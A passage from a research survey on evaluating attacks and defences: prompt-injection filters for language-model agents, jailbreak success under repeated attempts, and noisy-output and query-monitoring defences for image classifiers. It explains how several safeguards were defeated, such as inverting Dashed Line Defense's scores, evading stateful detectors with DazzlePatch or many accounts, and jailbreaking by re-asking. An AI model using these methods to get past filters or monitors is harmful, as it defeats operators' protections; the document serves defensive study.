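| Filtering | Protect AI | 15% | 90% |
| | PromptGuard | 26% | 94% |
| | PIGuard | 0% | 71% |
| | Model Armor | 28% | 90% |
| Secret knowledge | Data Sentinel | – | Bypassed in every case |
| | MELON | 0% | 89% |

MetaSecAlign's designers reported the 2% figure, but Nasr and colleagues measured 5% when they repeated the fixed attacks. Data Sentinel has no success rate because the test measured how accurately the model did a task that the attacker had substituted for its original one. Accuracy was over 80%, about the same as for a model with no defence. Data Sentinel's designers had reported that it missed almost no attacks, including ones made with GCG.

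On Gemini 2.5 Pro with no defence, the fixed attacks succeeded 30% of the time and the search 100%. Spotlighting lowered the success rate of the fixed attacks, the easier test, only to 28%. Nasr and colleagues report that fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against the two prompting defences they tested on injections, but their detailed results show that the 1% comes from adding Spotlighting to MetaSecAlign, where the rate was already 5%.

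The model behind the defence mattered as much as the defence did. Against GPT-5 Mini, a small OpenAI model, the fixed attacks never succeeded, with or without a defence, so they couldn't be used to measure whether a defence helped. The adaptive search succeeded in 75% of scenarios on the undefended model, 47% with Spotlighting, 49% with PIGuard and 81% with Protect AI. Spotlighting and PIGuard therefore still gave some protection. The researchers expect that a larger search budget would remove it, but they didn't test this.

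PIGuard, the filter that resisted attacks best, blocked so much harmless material that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 39% of its ordinary tasks with it, compared with 74% without a defence. Nasr and colleagues doubt that PIGuard would keep its small advantage if its owner adjusted it to raise fewer false alarms. They still think filters are worth having against casual attackers.

Twenty-nine scenarios appeared in both the competition and the automated search. At least one participant succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69%. This is the most quoted comparison in the paper, but it favours the participants, because it combines the successes of up to about 500 people per scenario and compares them with a single run of a search whose results vary widely between runs. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, slightly more than the search, and the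 other two did worse than the search.

People also did not always beat automated attacks elsewhere. Li and colleagues' human testers broke RR, also called Circuit Breakers, on about half of the *HarmBench* requests, while the reinforcement-learning attack broke it on all of the *HarmBench* requests in its test. The two studies gave their attackers very different amounts of time and feedback, so the results don't show which kind of attacker is better. They do show that the 8.3% success rate of Li and colleagues' six automated attacks combined was a poor guide to what a better program would find a year later.

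### What the attackers knew and had

Most of the twelve results don't show whether defences built for white-box attackers fail against black-box ones, because many of the designers had tuned and tested against fixed lists of known attacks and had never faced a serious white-box attacker. A fixed list is a very narrow set of inputs, and a defence can handle all of it without resisting anything else. R2D2 is much closer to a defence built for white-box attackers, since its training ran a gradient attack inside the loop.

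The only direct comparison of access levels also goes against that reading. Against the RPO defence, the gradient attack GCG succeeded 96% of the time and reinforcement learning 98%. Both rates were close to the maximum, so relying on gradients was no handicap there. Nasr and colleagues nevertheless call current gradient attacks on text unreliable and recommend the other three kinds. They ran GCG on only one defence, so their results don't show how it would have done against the other eleven.

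Gradient attacks have improved since then. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents, mostly Claude Opus 4.6, designed new white-box attacks by studying more than 30 existing ones, then writing and testing variants. Their best attack, developed on unrelated models, succeeded on all 50 test cases against MetaSecAlign, while the best earlier method, after tuning, succeeded on 82%. In a second test, on a model that OpenAI built to screen messages for harm, the new attacks reached a success rate of 80% and the older ones 47.5%. Most of the gain came from combining known techniques and adjusting their settings.

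The MetaSecAlign task was simpler than the one Nasr and colleagues used, because the attacker only had to make the model print a particular word. Their 96% and this 100% therefore can't show whether search or gradients work better. But the jump from 82% to 100% means that some of the apparent weakness of white-box attacks on text came from the algorithms of the time. Gradients are less useful for attacking text because text is discrete, but a better search can make up for part of that.

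Knowing how a defence works seems to help an attacker about as much as a better search does. On Llama 3.3 70B with MELON, the evolutionary search succeeded in 76% of scenarios when it had no information about the defence. When it was given the paper and implementation details, which MELON's designers had published, it succeeded in 95%, because it soon found injections that took effect only in the first of MELON's two runs.

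The attackers in this study had no access to model weights except in the GCG test, but they had other information that someone attacking a commercial product would normally lack. The reinforcement-learning attacker received the methods section of each defence's paper and a score based partly on the target's token probabilities. Against the classifiers, the search used the classifier's confidence score for each attempt. These assumptions are sensible for a worst-case test, but they make the success rates too high to be estimates of what an ordinary attacker would achieve.

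Nasr and colleagues left out CaMeL and similar defences because their attack was bound to fail against them in most of their scenarios. These systems have the model plan its actions from the user's request before it reads any untrusted material, so an instruction hidden in an email arrives too late to change the plan. Because this protection comes from the order of the steps, it holds for any wording of the injection. It works only for tasks the model can plan without reading the data first, which excludes a request such as "do whatever this email asks".

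## Defences aimed at black-box attackers: noisy outputs and query monitoring

Most black-box attacks depend on sending the target many queries. A company that offers its model only through an online service can exploit this without retraining the model, either by making each answer less informative or by recording the queries and looking for signs of an attack.

### Noise in inputs and scores

The simplest defence adds a little random noise to every image before the model classifies it. Score-based attacks choose their next step by comparing the scores of similar images, and the noise shifts those scores by amounts the attacker can't predict. Honest users lose some accuracy, because the noise occasionally changes the predicted label.

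Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026), in *Random Logit Scaling*, add the randomness after classification instead. A classifier computes a raw score, or logit, for every label and then converts the logits into probabilities. Their defence multiplies all the logits for a query by one random number $m$, drawn afresh each time from a range such as 0.5 to 10. If $p_i$ and $p_j$ are the true probabilities of two labels, the reported ones satisfy

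$$\frac{p'_i}{p'_j} = \left(\frac{p_i}{p_j}\right)^{m} .$$

Because $m$ is positive, the more likely label stays ahead and accuracy doesn't change, but the margin between the labels varies widely. With two labels at 0.6 and 0.4, the true margin is 0.20, but the attacker sees 0.10 if $m$ is 0.5 and 0.97 if $m$ is 10. Square Attack keeps any change that shrinks the margin, so a single small $m$ can make a useless change look like the best so far, and the attacker then rejects better ones.

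The table gives attack success rates against a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 0.05 per pixel value and 10,000 queries.

| Defence | Accuracy lost | NES | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.5% | 100% |
| Input noise, standard deviation 0.01 | 0.8 points | 96.3% | 89.8% |
| Input noise, standard deviation 0.02 | 3.4 points | 88.4% | 79.0% |
| Random logit scaling, 0.5 to 10 | 0 | 79.4% | 59.9% |
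| Random logit scaling, 0.5 to 1,000 | 0 | 73.0% | 43.1% |

Small differences between these results mean little. The paper's tables give figures from 56% to 69% for nominally identical tests of Square Attack against scaling from 0.5 to 10, a wider spread than sampling error would explain with 1,000 or more images.

This defence makes the probabilities less accurate for users who rely on them. The calibration error, the gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, rose from 2.7% to between 4.0% and 4.5%.

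An attacker can send the same image several times and average the answers. In a shorter test, averaging ten queries per step raised Square Attack's success against the narrower range from 40% to 55%, and averaging a hundred raised it to 74%. Another method seems to need far fewer queries. Dashtbani and colleagues assume that the service returns the scaled logits, and every logit in one answer is multiplied by the same $m$. Dividing the gap between the top two logits by the gap between the first and third therefore cancels $m$ exactly. AutoAttack uses a similar ratio in its loss for networks with very large scores. The ratio still reaches zero when the label is about to flip, so Square Attack could minimise it without any noise.

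### Scores that mislead by design

An older defence, Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA), uses no randomness. In its first version, the reported margin rises over short ranges when the true margin falls, which misleads the attacker about which changes help. An attacker who knows this can keep the changes that increase the reported margin. A second version mixes correct and reversed slopes. Dashtbani and colleagues beat it by reversing direction whenever progress stalled, which raised Square Attack's success from 46% to 81%. Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, used the same method and then designed a replacement defence meant to hinder searches in both directions.

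Dashed Line Defense divides the possible margins into intervals of length $\tau$, and each interval into thin slices. In alternate slices the reported margin rises or falls with the true one, and a setting $h$ fixes the two slopes. With the published settings, $\tau = 6$ and $h = 0.3$, a true margin $L$ between 0 and 6 appears as either

$$1.8 + 0.7L \qquad \text{or} \qquad 1.8 - 0.3L .$$

Suppose the attacker has an image with a true margin of 3.0, which appears as 3.9. A small change lowers the true margin to 2.8, which falls in the other kind of slice and appears as 0.96, so the attacker accepts it. From there, lowering the true margin to 2.0 makes it appear as 3.2, and lowering it to 1.1 makes it appear as 1.47. Both look worse than 0.96, so the attacker is stuck unless a lucky jump takes the margin below zero.

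On a WideResNet-50 and ImageNet photographs that it classified correctly, 2,500 queries of Square Attack reduced accuracy to 1.6% without the defence and 72.3% with it. Fu and colleagues then tried attackers that sometimes accept a worse-looking change, and the best of these reduced the defended network's accuracy to 60.9%. But the same tactic reduced the undefended network's accuracy only to 58.1%, so it is a weak attack even without the defence. Across three networks, the defence raised accuracy against this tactic by only three to five percentage points.

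Anyone who knows $\tau$ and $h$ can undo the defence completely, which none of the four tactics that Fu and colleagues tested does. The falling line produces values from 0 to 1.8 and the rising line produces values from 1.8 to 6, so an attacker can tell from the reported margin which line produced it. An attacker who sees 0.96 can solve $1.8 - 0.3L = 0.96$ and recover the true margin of 2.8. The same method works in every other interval. An operator could choose different settings and keep them secret, but an attacker could probably infer them by submitting gradually changing images and noting where the margin jumps.

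Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, compute a misleading answer from the model's own gradients. If $f$ is the true margin, $\tilde f$ the reported one, and $\hat y$ and $\tilde y$ the true and reported probabilities, the defence approximately solves

$$\min_{\tilde y}\ \big\langle \nabla f(x), \nabla \tilde f(x) \big\rangle \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert \hat y - \tilde y \rVert_1 \le 0.5 ,$$

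while keeping the top label. This turns the gradient that an attacker would estimate away from the true one. Square Attack, with 1,000 queries, succeeded on 30.7% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 99.4% without a defence and 47.3% with random logit scaling. On an ImageNet vision transformer it succeeded on 33.8%, and there the older AAA did better, at 26.7%.

Two adaptive attacks on that transformer succeeded 24.0% and 30.1% of the time, less often than the ordinary attack. One averaged ten answers per step, which doesn't help against a defence that always gives the same answer. The other was the direction-reversing attack designed for AAA. These results are therefore weak evidence of how well the defence would resist an attacker who adapts to gradient confusion itself.

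The defence adds about 15% to computing time and distorts the probabilities more than rival defences do. On ImageNet, its changes to the label probabilities add up to 0.58 on average, equivalent to moving 29 percentage points of probability from some labels to others. The total is 0.33 for random logit scaling and 0.11 for input noise.

### Attackers who ignore the scores

Logit scaling, Dashed Line Defense and gradient confusion all leave the label unchanged, so an attacker who uses only labels gets the same answers as from an undefended model. Dashtbani et al. and Fu et al. both acknowledge this. An attacker can always ignore the scores, so a defence that only alters them can't protect a model better than withholding them would, and label-only attacks such as HopSkipJumpAttack work even when scores are withheld. Returning altered scores makes sense because customers want scores, but that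 reason weakens as the distortion grows.

Input noise disrupts label-only attacks because it makes labels near the decision boundary unpredictable. A transfer attack avoids all four defences because the attacker searches on a surrogate model and may submit only the finished image.

Defences that alter the output scores can let a model pass black-box tests while its adversarial examples remain, much as gradient masking does for white-box tests. The underlying classifier is unchanged, so an attacker with its weights could run PGD on it as if it had no defence. A low success rate for Square Attack therefore shouldn't be taken as evidence of robustness.

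### Recording past queries

Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed detecting the search instead of the finished adversarial example. Query-based attacks submit long runs of nearly identical images, which ordinary customers seldom do. Their system stores each account's recent queries and handles a new one as follows:

1. An encoder, a neural network trained to give similar pictures similar codes, turns the image into 256 numbers.
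2. The system finds the 50 nearest codes in the account's history and averages their distances from the new code.
3. If the average falls below a threshold, the system raises an alarm, and the operator can cancel the account.

They set the threshold so that 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training images would raise an alarm if all of them were submitted in random order. They measured how many accounts an attacker would need to produce one adversarial example, because an attacker can open another account using another phone number or credit card.

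| Attack, using labels only | Success rate | Queries | Accounts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 100% | 325,200 | 6,377 |
| Boundary Attack | 100% | 14,720 | 288 |
| NES with random brightness changes | 55% | 13,500 | 264 |
| NES with learned disguises | 76% | 13,400 | 97 |
| Surrogate trained on widely spaced queries | 14% | 8,192 | 82 |

The first two attacks raised an alarm about every 51 queries, which is as early as the design allows because the detector needs 50 earlier queries for comparison. Both attacks still succeeded every time, although detection increased the resources they required.

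Chen and colleagues then designed attacks against their own system. In what they call query blinding, the attacker alters each query so that it looks unlike the previous ones but should still get the same label. Changing the brightness barely helped. The most effective change used a second neural network, trained to redraw each image as differently as possible without changing its label, which cut the number of accounts to 97.

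An attacker with one account could flush the history by sending unrelated images just before each alarm. If the history holds 10,000 queries, this would take about 970,000 queries and cost roughly $1,500 at 2019 prices, compared with $20 without the defence. A patient attacker with many accounts would do better to send no more than 50 related queries from each. The Boundary Attack would then need 295 accounts, about as many as before, but would lose none of them and could reuse them once the stored queries expired.

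The detector misses any search run on a surrogate model, so Chen and colleagues combined it with ensemble adversarial training, which cut the success rate of one transferred attack from 73.8% to 14.4% but raised the error rate on clean images from 7.8% to 14.6%.

### Three detectors with a reported success rate of zero

Some later detectors, including Blacklight, compare each query with those of all customers, so spreading an attack over many accounts no longer hides it. The OARS attack beat several of them by adjusting its queries until fewer raised alarms. The designers of three newer detectors, GWAD, QPA and AdvQDet, then reported that OARS never succeeded against theirs. In 2026, *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, by Ali, Azad and colleagues, retested all three, with changes of up to 0.05 per pixel value in the runs below. A restart is a fresh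 run with a new random seed, after the detector has cleared its history.

| Detector | Evidence of an attack | Attack | Success rate | Queries flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GWAD | Patterns in the changes between successive queries | Ordinary Square Attack | 99.8% | 0.7% |
| QPA | Networks of similar queries | Square Attack, 150 squares per step, 4 restarts | 67.5% | 20.1% |
| QPA | | DazzlePatch, 4 restarts | 54.5% | 3.5% |
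| AdvQDet | Any earlier query with a similar code | Square Attack, 170 squares per step, 9 restarts | 24.5% | 99.7% |
| AdvQDet | | DazzlePatch, 9 restarts | 39.0% | 54.7% |

GWAD and QPA looked strong largely because their designers tested them mostly or only against L2 attacks. Square Attack succeeded against QPA on 1.0% of images under an L2 limit, but on 32.5% under an L-infinity limit. GWAD was weak even by its designers' own standard. With the L-infinity limit lowered to 0.01, 63.7% of the attacks produced images that also met the original L2 limit.

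AdvQDet was much harder to beat. It uses an encoder trained on adversarial images and usually recognises an attack within three queries, which is too few for OARS to adjust. Ali and colleagues designed DazzlePatch to evade it. The attacker keeps the central part of the photograph, about half its area, and in each query surrounds it with the border of a different photograph. The attacker then uses Square Attack to alter only the centre, and keeps searching after the first wrong answer to make the error strong enough to survive a change of border. At the end, the attacker restores the original border, so the finished image stays within the permitted change, although none of the queries did.

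DazzlePatch disproves the claim of complete robustness, but AdvQDet still hindered the attack. A single run succeeded on 21.0% of photographs, and AdvQDet flagged about 280 of its 700 queries. If the attacker lost an account for every flag, the attack would need almost as many accounts as the 288 that the Boundary Attack needed in 2019. The evaluation's highest success rate against AdvQDet, 75.5%, required 21 restarts and changes of up to 0.09, nearly twice the limit AdvQDet's designers had used.

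None of the three design teams had tested restarts, although a detector with limited storage must eventually clear its history. QPA does so every 24 hours, so ten runs would take an attacker ten days. Ali and colleagues also found that randomly cropping each image before processing, which removes some of the false border, reduced DazzlePatch's success against AdvQDet after nine restarts from 39.0% to 21.5%.

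Blacklight matches exact fingerprints of parts of an image, so small random changes can break the match. In *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026), Blacklight caught rival attacks 95% to 100% of the time but never detected a randomized label-only attack.

### False alarms and stored queries

A more sensitive detector catches more attackers but also flags more legitimate customers. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023) treat this trade-off as fundamental and derive upper limits on detection rates for a general class of encoders. Even a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per image is high if an alarm closes an account. If false alarms are independent, a customer who sends 1,000 images has a 63% chance of triggering at least one.

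That rate also came from a varied set of images, whereas some honest users send very similar ones. AdvQDet's designers hadn't reported its false alarm rate, so Ali and colleagues measured it on German traffic signs. At a similarity threshold of 0.90, 91% of the 30 km/h signs were wrongly flagged because they resembled images of other signs. Raising the threshold to 0.95 reduced this to 32%, but the rate for 80 km/h signs was still 73%. AdvQDet responds to a flagged image by returning the stored answer for the earlier image it resembles, so a false alarm can give an honest user the label of a different speed limit.

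Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, try to distinguish attackers from customers who send many similar images, such as frames from a security camera. An attacker chooses each query based on earlier answers, so the scores form a pattern over time. Checking for that pattern as well as for similar images gave a false-positive rate of 6%, compared with 42% for an earlier detector, and still caught every attack in their main test. They expect the scores of ordinary video frames to be independent of each other, which seems doubtful when a car drives slowly across the picture. A 6% false-positive rate is also far too high to close accounts automatically.

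Every detector of this kind must record what customers submit. Chen and colleagues store codes instead of images partly for privacy, but the codes are designed to show when two images are alike, so someone who stole them and the encoder could check whether a customer had submitted a particular image. Deleting records quickly reduces this risk, but it also lets attackers start afresh, which helped DazzlePatch. A history shared by all customers makes extra accounts less useful to attackers, but it requires comparing each customer's images with everyone else's.

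Language models may need similar monitoring. In February 2026, Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues reported an automated attack on deployed safety classifiers in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, written for the UK AI Security Institute. The attack's only feedback was whether an input was flagged. Davies and colleagues recommend monitoring across many queries.

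## How the assumptions of a test change the robustness it reports

An attack success rate depends on both the model and the test. At least seven settings of the test can change it: the feedback the attacker gets, the query budget, the computing time, the size of the permitted change, whether the attack adapts to the target, the number of attempts, and who judges success. Published tests often differ in several of these, so two figures for the same model may not be comparable.

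### What the attacker gets

Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), surveyed 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers and sorted them by what the attacker knows and can do. Success depended heavily on how much of the model's output the attacker saw. In targeted attacks with 10,000 queries, the best label-only method succeeded 20% of the time, while attackers who saw every score succeeded almost every time.

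Many commercial services return scores for only the top few labels. Suya and colleagues found only one published attack designed for that case, the NES variant by Ilyas and colleagues. When Suya and colleagues adapted Square Attack to it, the adapted attack beat the NES variant but mostly did worse than SignFlip, which uses only labels. An attacker can always ignore the scores, so these poor results don't show that adding a few scores to the labels makes a service safer. They reflect how little work has gone into this setting.

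Comparisons between attacks are also unfair when one attacker has resources the other lacks. In the original comparison, ODS-RGF, a query attack guided by four surrogate models, needed 1,242 queries on average, while Square Attack, which had no surrogates, needed 2,317. Suya and colleagues then gave Square Attack the same four surrogates. Their attacker first tried examples built on the surrogates and used Square Attack only on the images where those failed, which lowered the average to 117 queries.

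Computing time matters most for transfer attacks, which run almost entirely on the attacker's own machine. Papers usually compare them after a fixed number of steps, although a step may take far longer in one attack than in another. Suya and colleagues ran eleven transfer attacks for 30 minutes on each batch of five images, trying to make the classifier give a chosen wrong label. After the usual 40 steps, MIDI-FGSM fooled a DenseNet-201 classifier on fewer than 20% of images. With more steps it reached nearly 80%, and still took less time than 40 steps of a slower attack. It also overtook SMI-FGSM, which had looked slightly better at equal step counts but ran at about half the speed. The test used only 100 images, but a gap of about sixty points is too large to be chance.

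An attacker who cannot query the target has difficulty knowing when to stop. The attacks fooled the surrogates almost at once, long before they reached their best results on the target. Against an adversarially trained network, success peaked at about ten steps, while the loss on the surrogates kept rising. A tester who reports the peak success rate gives the attacker knowledge that a real one would lack.

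With query attacks, the attacker may have to choose between saving queries and saving time. BayesOpt and RayS are both label-only methods, but BayesOpt is more complex and builds a statistical model of the target to choose each query. BayesOpt succeeded more often when both had few queries, but RayS did much better for the same local running time. An attacker who fears detection would therefore prefer BayesOpt, while one who owns a device with the model locked inside can query freely and would prefer RayS.

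White-box comparisons have similar faults. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) point out in *AttackBench* that each new gradient attack seems to beat its predecessors, but the attacks are tested under different settings and with different numbers of passes through the target model.

The size of the permitted change can matter as much as the attacker's access to the model. When Suya and colleagues halved the limit from 16/255 to 8/255, some attacks' success rates on ordinary networks fell from close to 100% to below 60%. In *RobustBlack*, attacks on a robust network also succeeded much more often with a larger limit. Proven robustness also depends on the limit. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, cites a certified defence, DensePure, whose guaranteed accuracy on ImageNet drops from 77.8% to 54.6% when the L2 limit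 triples.

### Attacks that learn from failure

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) presents a benchmark that measures how much an attacker gains by seeing the target's replies. In each of its 21 scenarios, the target is a language model doing a job such as sorting support tickets or deciding on a conference paper, and the attacker controls one part of what the target reads. A program checks the target's output for a forbidden result, such as accepting a paper whose review scores are too low. The attacker, also a language model, has up to 15 rounds. After each failure, it reads the reply and the program's verdict before trying again, while the target has no memory of earlier rounds.

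Three models attacked and defended in every pairing, five times per scenario, for a total of 945 contests. The table shows the share of each defender's 315 contests that the attackers had won by a given round.

| Rounds allowed | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% |
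| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |

A one-round test would have found all three models almost perfectly secure. Success was still rising at round 15, a limit that the researchers chose to save computing costs, so the last row isn't a ceiling either. (The abstract that Jain and colleagues published with the machine-learning conference ICML gives a slightly higher range for 15 rounds, 8.3% to 19.0%.)

More rounds give the attacker more attempts as well as more information. To separate the two, Jain and colleagues ran three scenarios with attackers that couldn't see their earlier attempts or the replies. Under the same limit of 15 attempts, these attackers won none of 36 contests, while attackers that could see both won 13 of 36. The sample is small enough that a true win rate of nearly 10% could still produce no wins in 36. But in these scenarios, learning from earlier attempts mattered more than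 repetition.

Attacks that had worked on one model often failed on another. The researchers saved the messages from 62 successful contests and replayed them against all three defenders. The messages worked again on the model they were written for in 67.2% of trials, but on the other two in only 11.8%. Messages written for GPT-5.4 succeeded against Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, while those written for Gemini succeeded against GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114. A fixed list of attacks collected on one model can therefore make another look much safer than it is, a problem the study of twelve defences also found.

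Attackers called "adaptive" can differ greatly in skill. As the defender, Opus lost 14.3% of its contests against another copy of Opus and 2.9% against GPT-5.4. Some attacking models may also refuse to write certain attacks, which lowers the attack success rate without making the defender safer.

Results also depend on whether the defender remembers earlier rounds. In a separate test on three scenarios, an Opus attacker won 57.4% of contests against defenders that forgot each round and 31.5% against those that remembered. When the researchers rewrote the attacker's instructions to suit a continuing conversation, the attacker won only 14.8%. But memory doesn't always favour the defender. Nearly all the successful human jailbreaks in the study by Li and colleagues took more than one message.

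### One success in many attempts

Suppose an attack has the same chance $p$ of working each time, and the attempts are independent. The chance that all $K$ attempts fail is $(1-p)^K$, so

$$P(\text{at least one success}) = 1 - (1-p)^K .$$

An attack that works 1% of the time has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts and a 95% chance in 300. In general, an attack with a small success probability $p$ needs about $3/p$ attempts to reach a 95% chance. An attack that works once in 10,000 tries would need about 30,000 attempts, which a program can easily make unless the operator limits or monitors queries.

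The formula always overestimates the attacker's success if it uses an average success rate for requests that differ in difficulty, because extra attempts are wasted on requests that are already broken or nearly impossible. Suppose that half of a set of requests succeed on 2% of attempts and the other half never do. The average is 1%, so the formula predicts that the attacker will have succeeded on 63% of the requests after 100 attempts at each. The actual figure is 43%, and no number of attempts will take it above 50%.

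Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, model this variation with a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. If $\text{ASR}_n$ is the share of requests broken within $n$ attempts, their result for a larger number $N$ is

$$1 - \text{ASR}_N \approx (1 - \text{ASR}_n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha} .$$

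The exponent $\alpha$ is estimated from the data and is small when many requests have a near-zero chance of being broken on any one attempt. Suppose the attacker has broken 60% of requests after 100 attempts. With $\alpha = 0.4$, the formula predicts 84% after 1,000 attempts. If all the requests were equally hard, the figure would be 99.99%.

A tester can also underestimate an attack's success. A natural method is to try each request 100 times, treat the observed success rate as its true chance, and calculate the result for 1,000 attempts. This gives too low a figure because it treats any request that failed all 100 times as impossible. Feng and colleagues compared this method and their own with real runs of 1,000 attempts on 159 requests from *HarmBench*. For an attack on GPT-4.1-mini that made random changes to the letters of each request, the natural method predicted 77.2% success and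 theirs predicted 89.4%. The true figure was 92.6%. Over twelve combinations of attack, model and judge, the average error was 12.0 percentage points for the natural method and 1.7 for theirs.

Which attack looks stronger may depend on the number of attempts. On a single try against GPT-4.1-mini, the random letter changes did worse than ADV-LLM, a model trained to write adversarial strings. By 15 attempts they had overtaken it, and after 1,000 they had succeeded on 92.6% of requests, compared with 75.2% for ADV-LLM. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar reversal on Vicuna, an open model. An attack that rewrites the request over several rounds scored 64% with up to 25 replies from the target, while DeepInception, which wraps the request in nested fiction, scored 32% with one reply. When each attack was allowed at most five replies, DeepInception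 scored 66% and the rewriting attack 16%. The change also reduced the rewriting attack's starting points from five to one, so the number of replies may explain only part of the reversal.

Attempts also have to differ from one another. If the attacker sends the same prompt each time and the model always picks its most likely reply, 100 attempts reveal no more than one. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) describes a test that came close to this. The prompt for each request never varied, and the 100 replies differed only through small numerical effects of how the server grouped its work. The paper recommends counting the distinct replies to each request and dividing by the number of attempts. A result near 1 is necessary for independence but not sufficient, since 100 differently worded refusals would also score 1.

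The formula assumes that every attempt has the same probability of success, $p$. If the attacker learns from earlier attempts, later ones are more likely to succeed, so a $p$ measured on first attempts understates the risk. If a detector closes the account after 50 queries, the formula overstates the risk when it counts attempts beyond that limit.

*The Great Pretender* (2026) uses a stricter rule, counting an attack on a request as successful only if every attempt works. An attack that works 90% of the time will almost certainly succeed at least once in ten attempts, but has only a 35% chance of succeeding all ten times. This rule measures how dependable an attack is, but it measures safety poorly when an attacker needs a bomb recipe only once. It also makes a model look more robust as the number of attempts rises.

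### Who decides that an attack worked

Nguyen and colleagues tried eight jailbreaks on three open models and graded the replies in three ways. The first method counted a jailbreak as a success if the reply contained no stock refusal phrases. The second was a classifier trained on human preferences between answers. The third was a language model, Qwen3, instructed to score how specific and convincing each answer was. The table combines the results for 50 requests on each of the three models.

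| Attack | No refusal phrase | Trained classifier | Qwen3 judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into less common languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Nested fiction (DeepInception) | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasive rewording | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |

Translation was the best of the eight attacks under the first two methods and the worst under the third. Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 final Vicuna replies that the classifier's procedure had selected, and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English. Such replies contain no refusal, but they don't help anyone. The other rows show that the classifier isn't simply more lenient than Qwen3. Nobody had checked the Qwen3 judge against human labels in this setting, and Qwen3 had also written the persuasive prompts, which may have raised their score.

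A judge's mistakes accumulate over repeated attempts just as successes do. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, independently each time, it will flag at least one of 100 replies for 63% of requests, even if every reply is harmless. Nguyen and colleagues asked Llama 2 each of 50 harmful requests 100 times, with no jailbreak and an ordinary amount of randomness in its replies. The share of requests that succeeded at least once was 100% by the refusal-phrase method, 80% by the classifier, 50% by Qwen3, and about 42% by one researcher's informal reading. Some of the supposed successes were incoherent text containing words from the request. All three automated methods had found no successes in the single-attempt test, so even by the lowest estimate, asking repeatedly was an effective attack.

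Validating automated judges on ordinary replies may not be enough. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares the judges with human labels and reports that they become less reliable on replies to adversarial prompts, on models they were not validated on, and on some categories of harm, which are the conditions under which testers use them.

Even when a fixed program scores the attacks, the result depends on the rule it applies. The main rule in *Adaptive Adversaries* usually checks particular fields of the output. Jain and colleagues also applied a broader rule that searches the whole output for protected text, including inside refusals. Under the broader rule, the number of successful attacks rose from 108 to 152 out of 945. The attack success rate rose from 7.9% to 15.2% for Opus and from 9.5% to 10.8% for GPT-5.4, which reversed their order. The difference between the two models isn't statistically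 significant under either rule, so the benchmark doesn't establish which is safer overall. In some of the extra cases, the model repeated text that the attacker had supplied, which breaks the output rule without revealing a secret.

### Realistic attackers or the strongest ones

Researchers disagree about which attacker a test should assume. One side wants an attacker stronger than any the system will meet, much as engineers design bridges to carry several times the expected load. No tester can search all the inputs, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about $10^{90}$ strings of 20 tokens. If a model stays safe even when the tester can alter its internal activity or retrain it slightly, dangerous prompts that the tester missed should be rare.

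*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) tests this idea on language models with several safety methods. The success of some attacks on the weights or internal activity correlated with the success of held-out prompt attacks, which supports using those particular attacks as a warning. Retraining on a few examples tended to exaggerate the danger from prompts. It may also restore behaviour that no prompt could produce, so failing this kind of test doesn't prove that an ordinary user could do harm with the model.

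The FAR.AI essay gives a different reason for worst-case testing. FAR.AI knew of no machine-learning system doing a non-trivial task that had withstood a well-resourced attack. Its best example is KataGo, a Go program that plays better than any human. An opponent trained with less than 14% of KataGo's computing power beat it in 97% of games. KataGo's high ability on ordinary inputs did not protect it against an opponent that looked for its weaknesses.

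The other side thinks much of this effort is aimed at attackers who don't exist. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue that real attackers use simple tactics and that companies have reasonably given adversarial examples a low priority. They searched a public database of AI incidents and found none involving adversarial examples or gradients. They also conducted the study of phishing pages that attackers had cropped, masked or blurred. Most of the pages that left the detector uncertain were simply unlike anything in its training data.

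One description of Facebook's spam defences shows that a test of one model may have little to do with a deployed system. The outer layers are meant to stop large-scale attacks, including long runs of queries, and combine machine learning with other methods. Few events reach the innermost layer, where deep learning is mostly used. The final decision draws on several layers and takes time, so an attacker doesn't get the immediate answer to each query that most black-box attacks need.

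Query counts also leave out human effort. Apruzzese and colleagues studied a 2021 contest where teams had to get phishing pages past a hidden detector with as few queries as possible. The winners used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied on their own expertise. Of 88 papers on adversarial machine learning at the four main security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave a cost in money, and none counted people's time.

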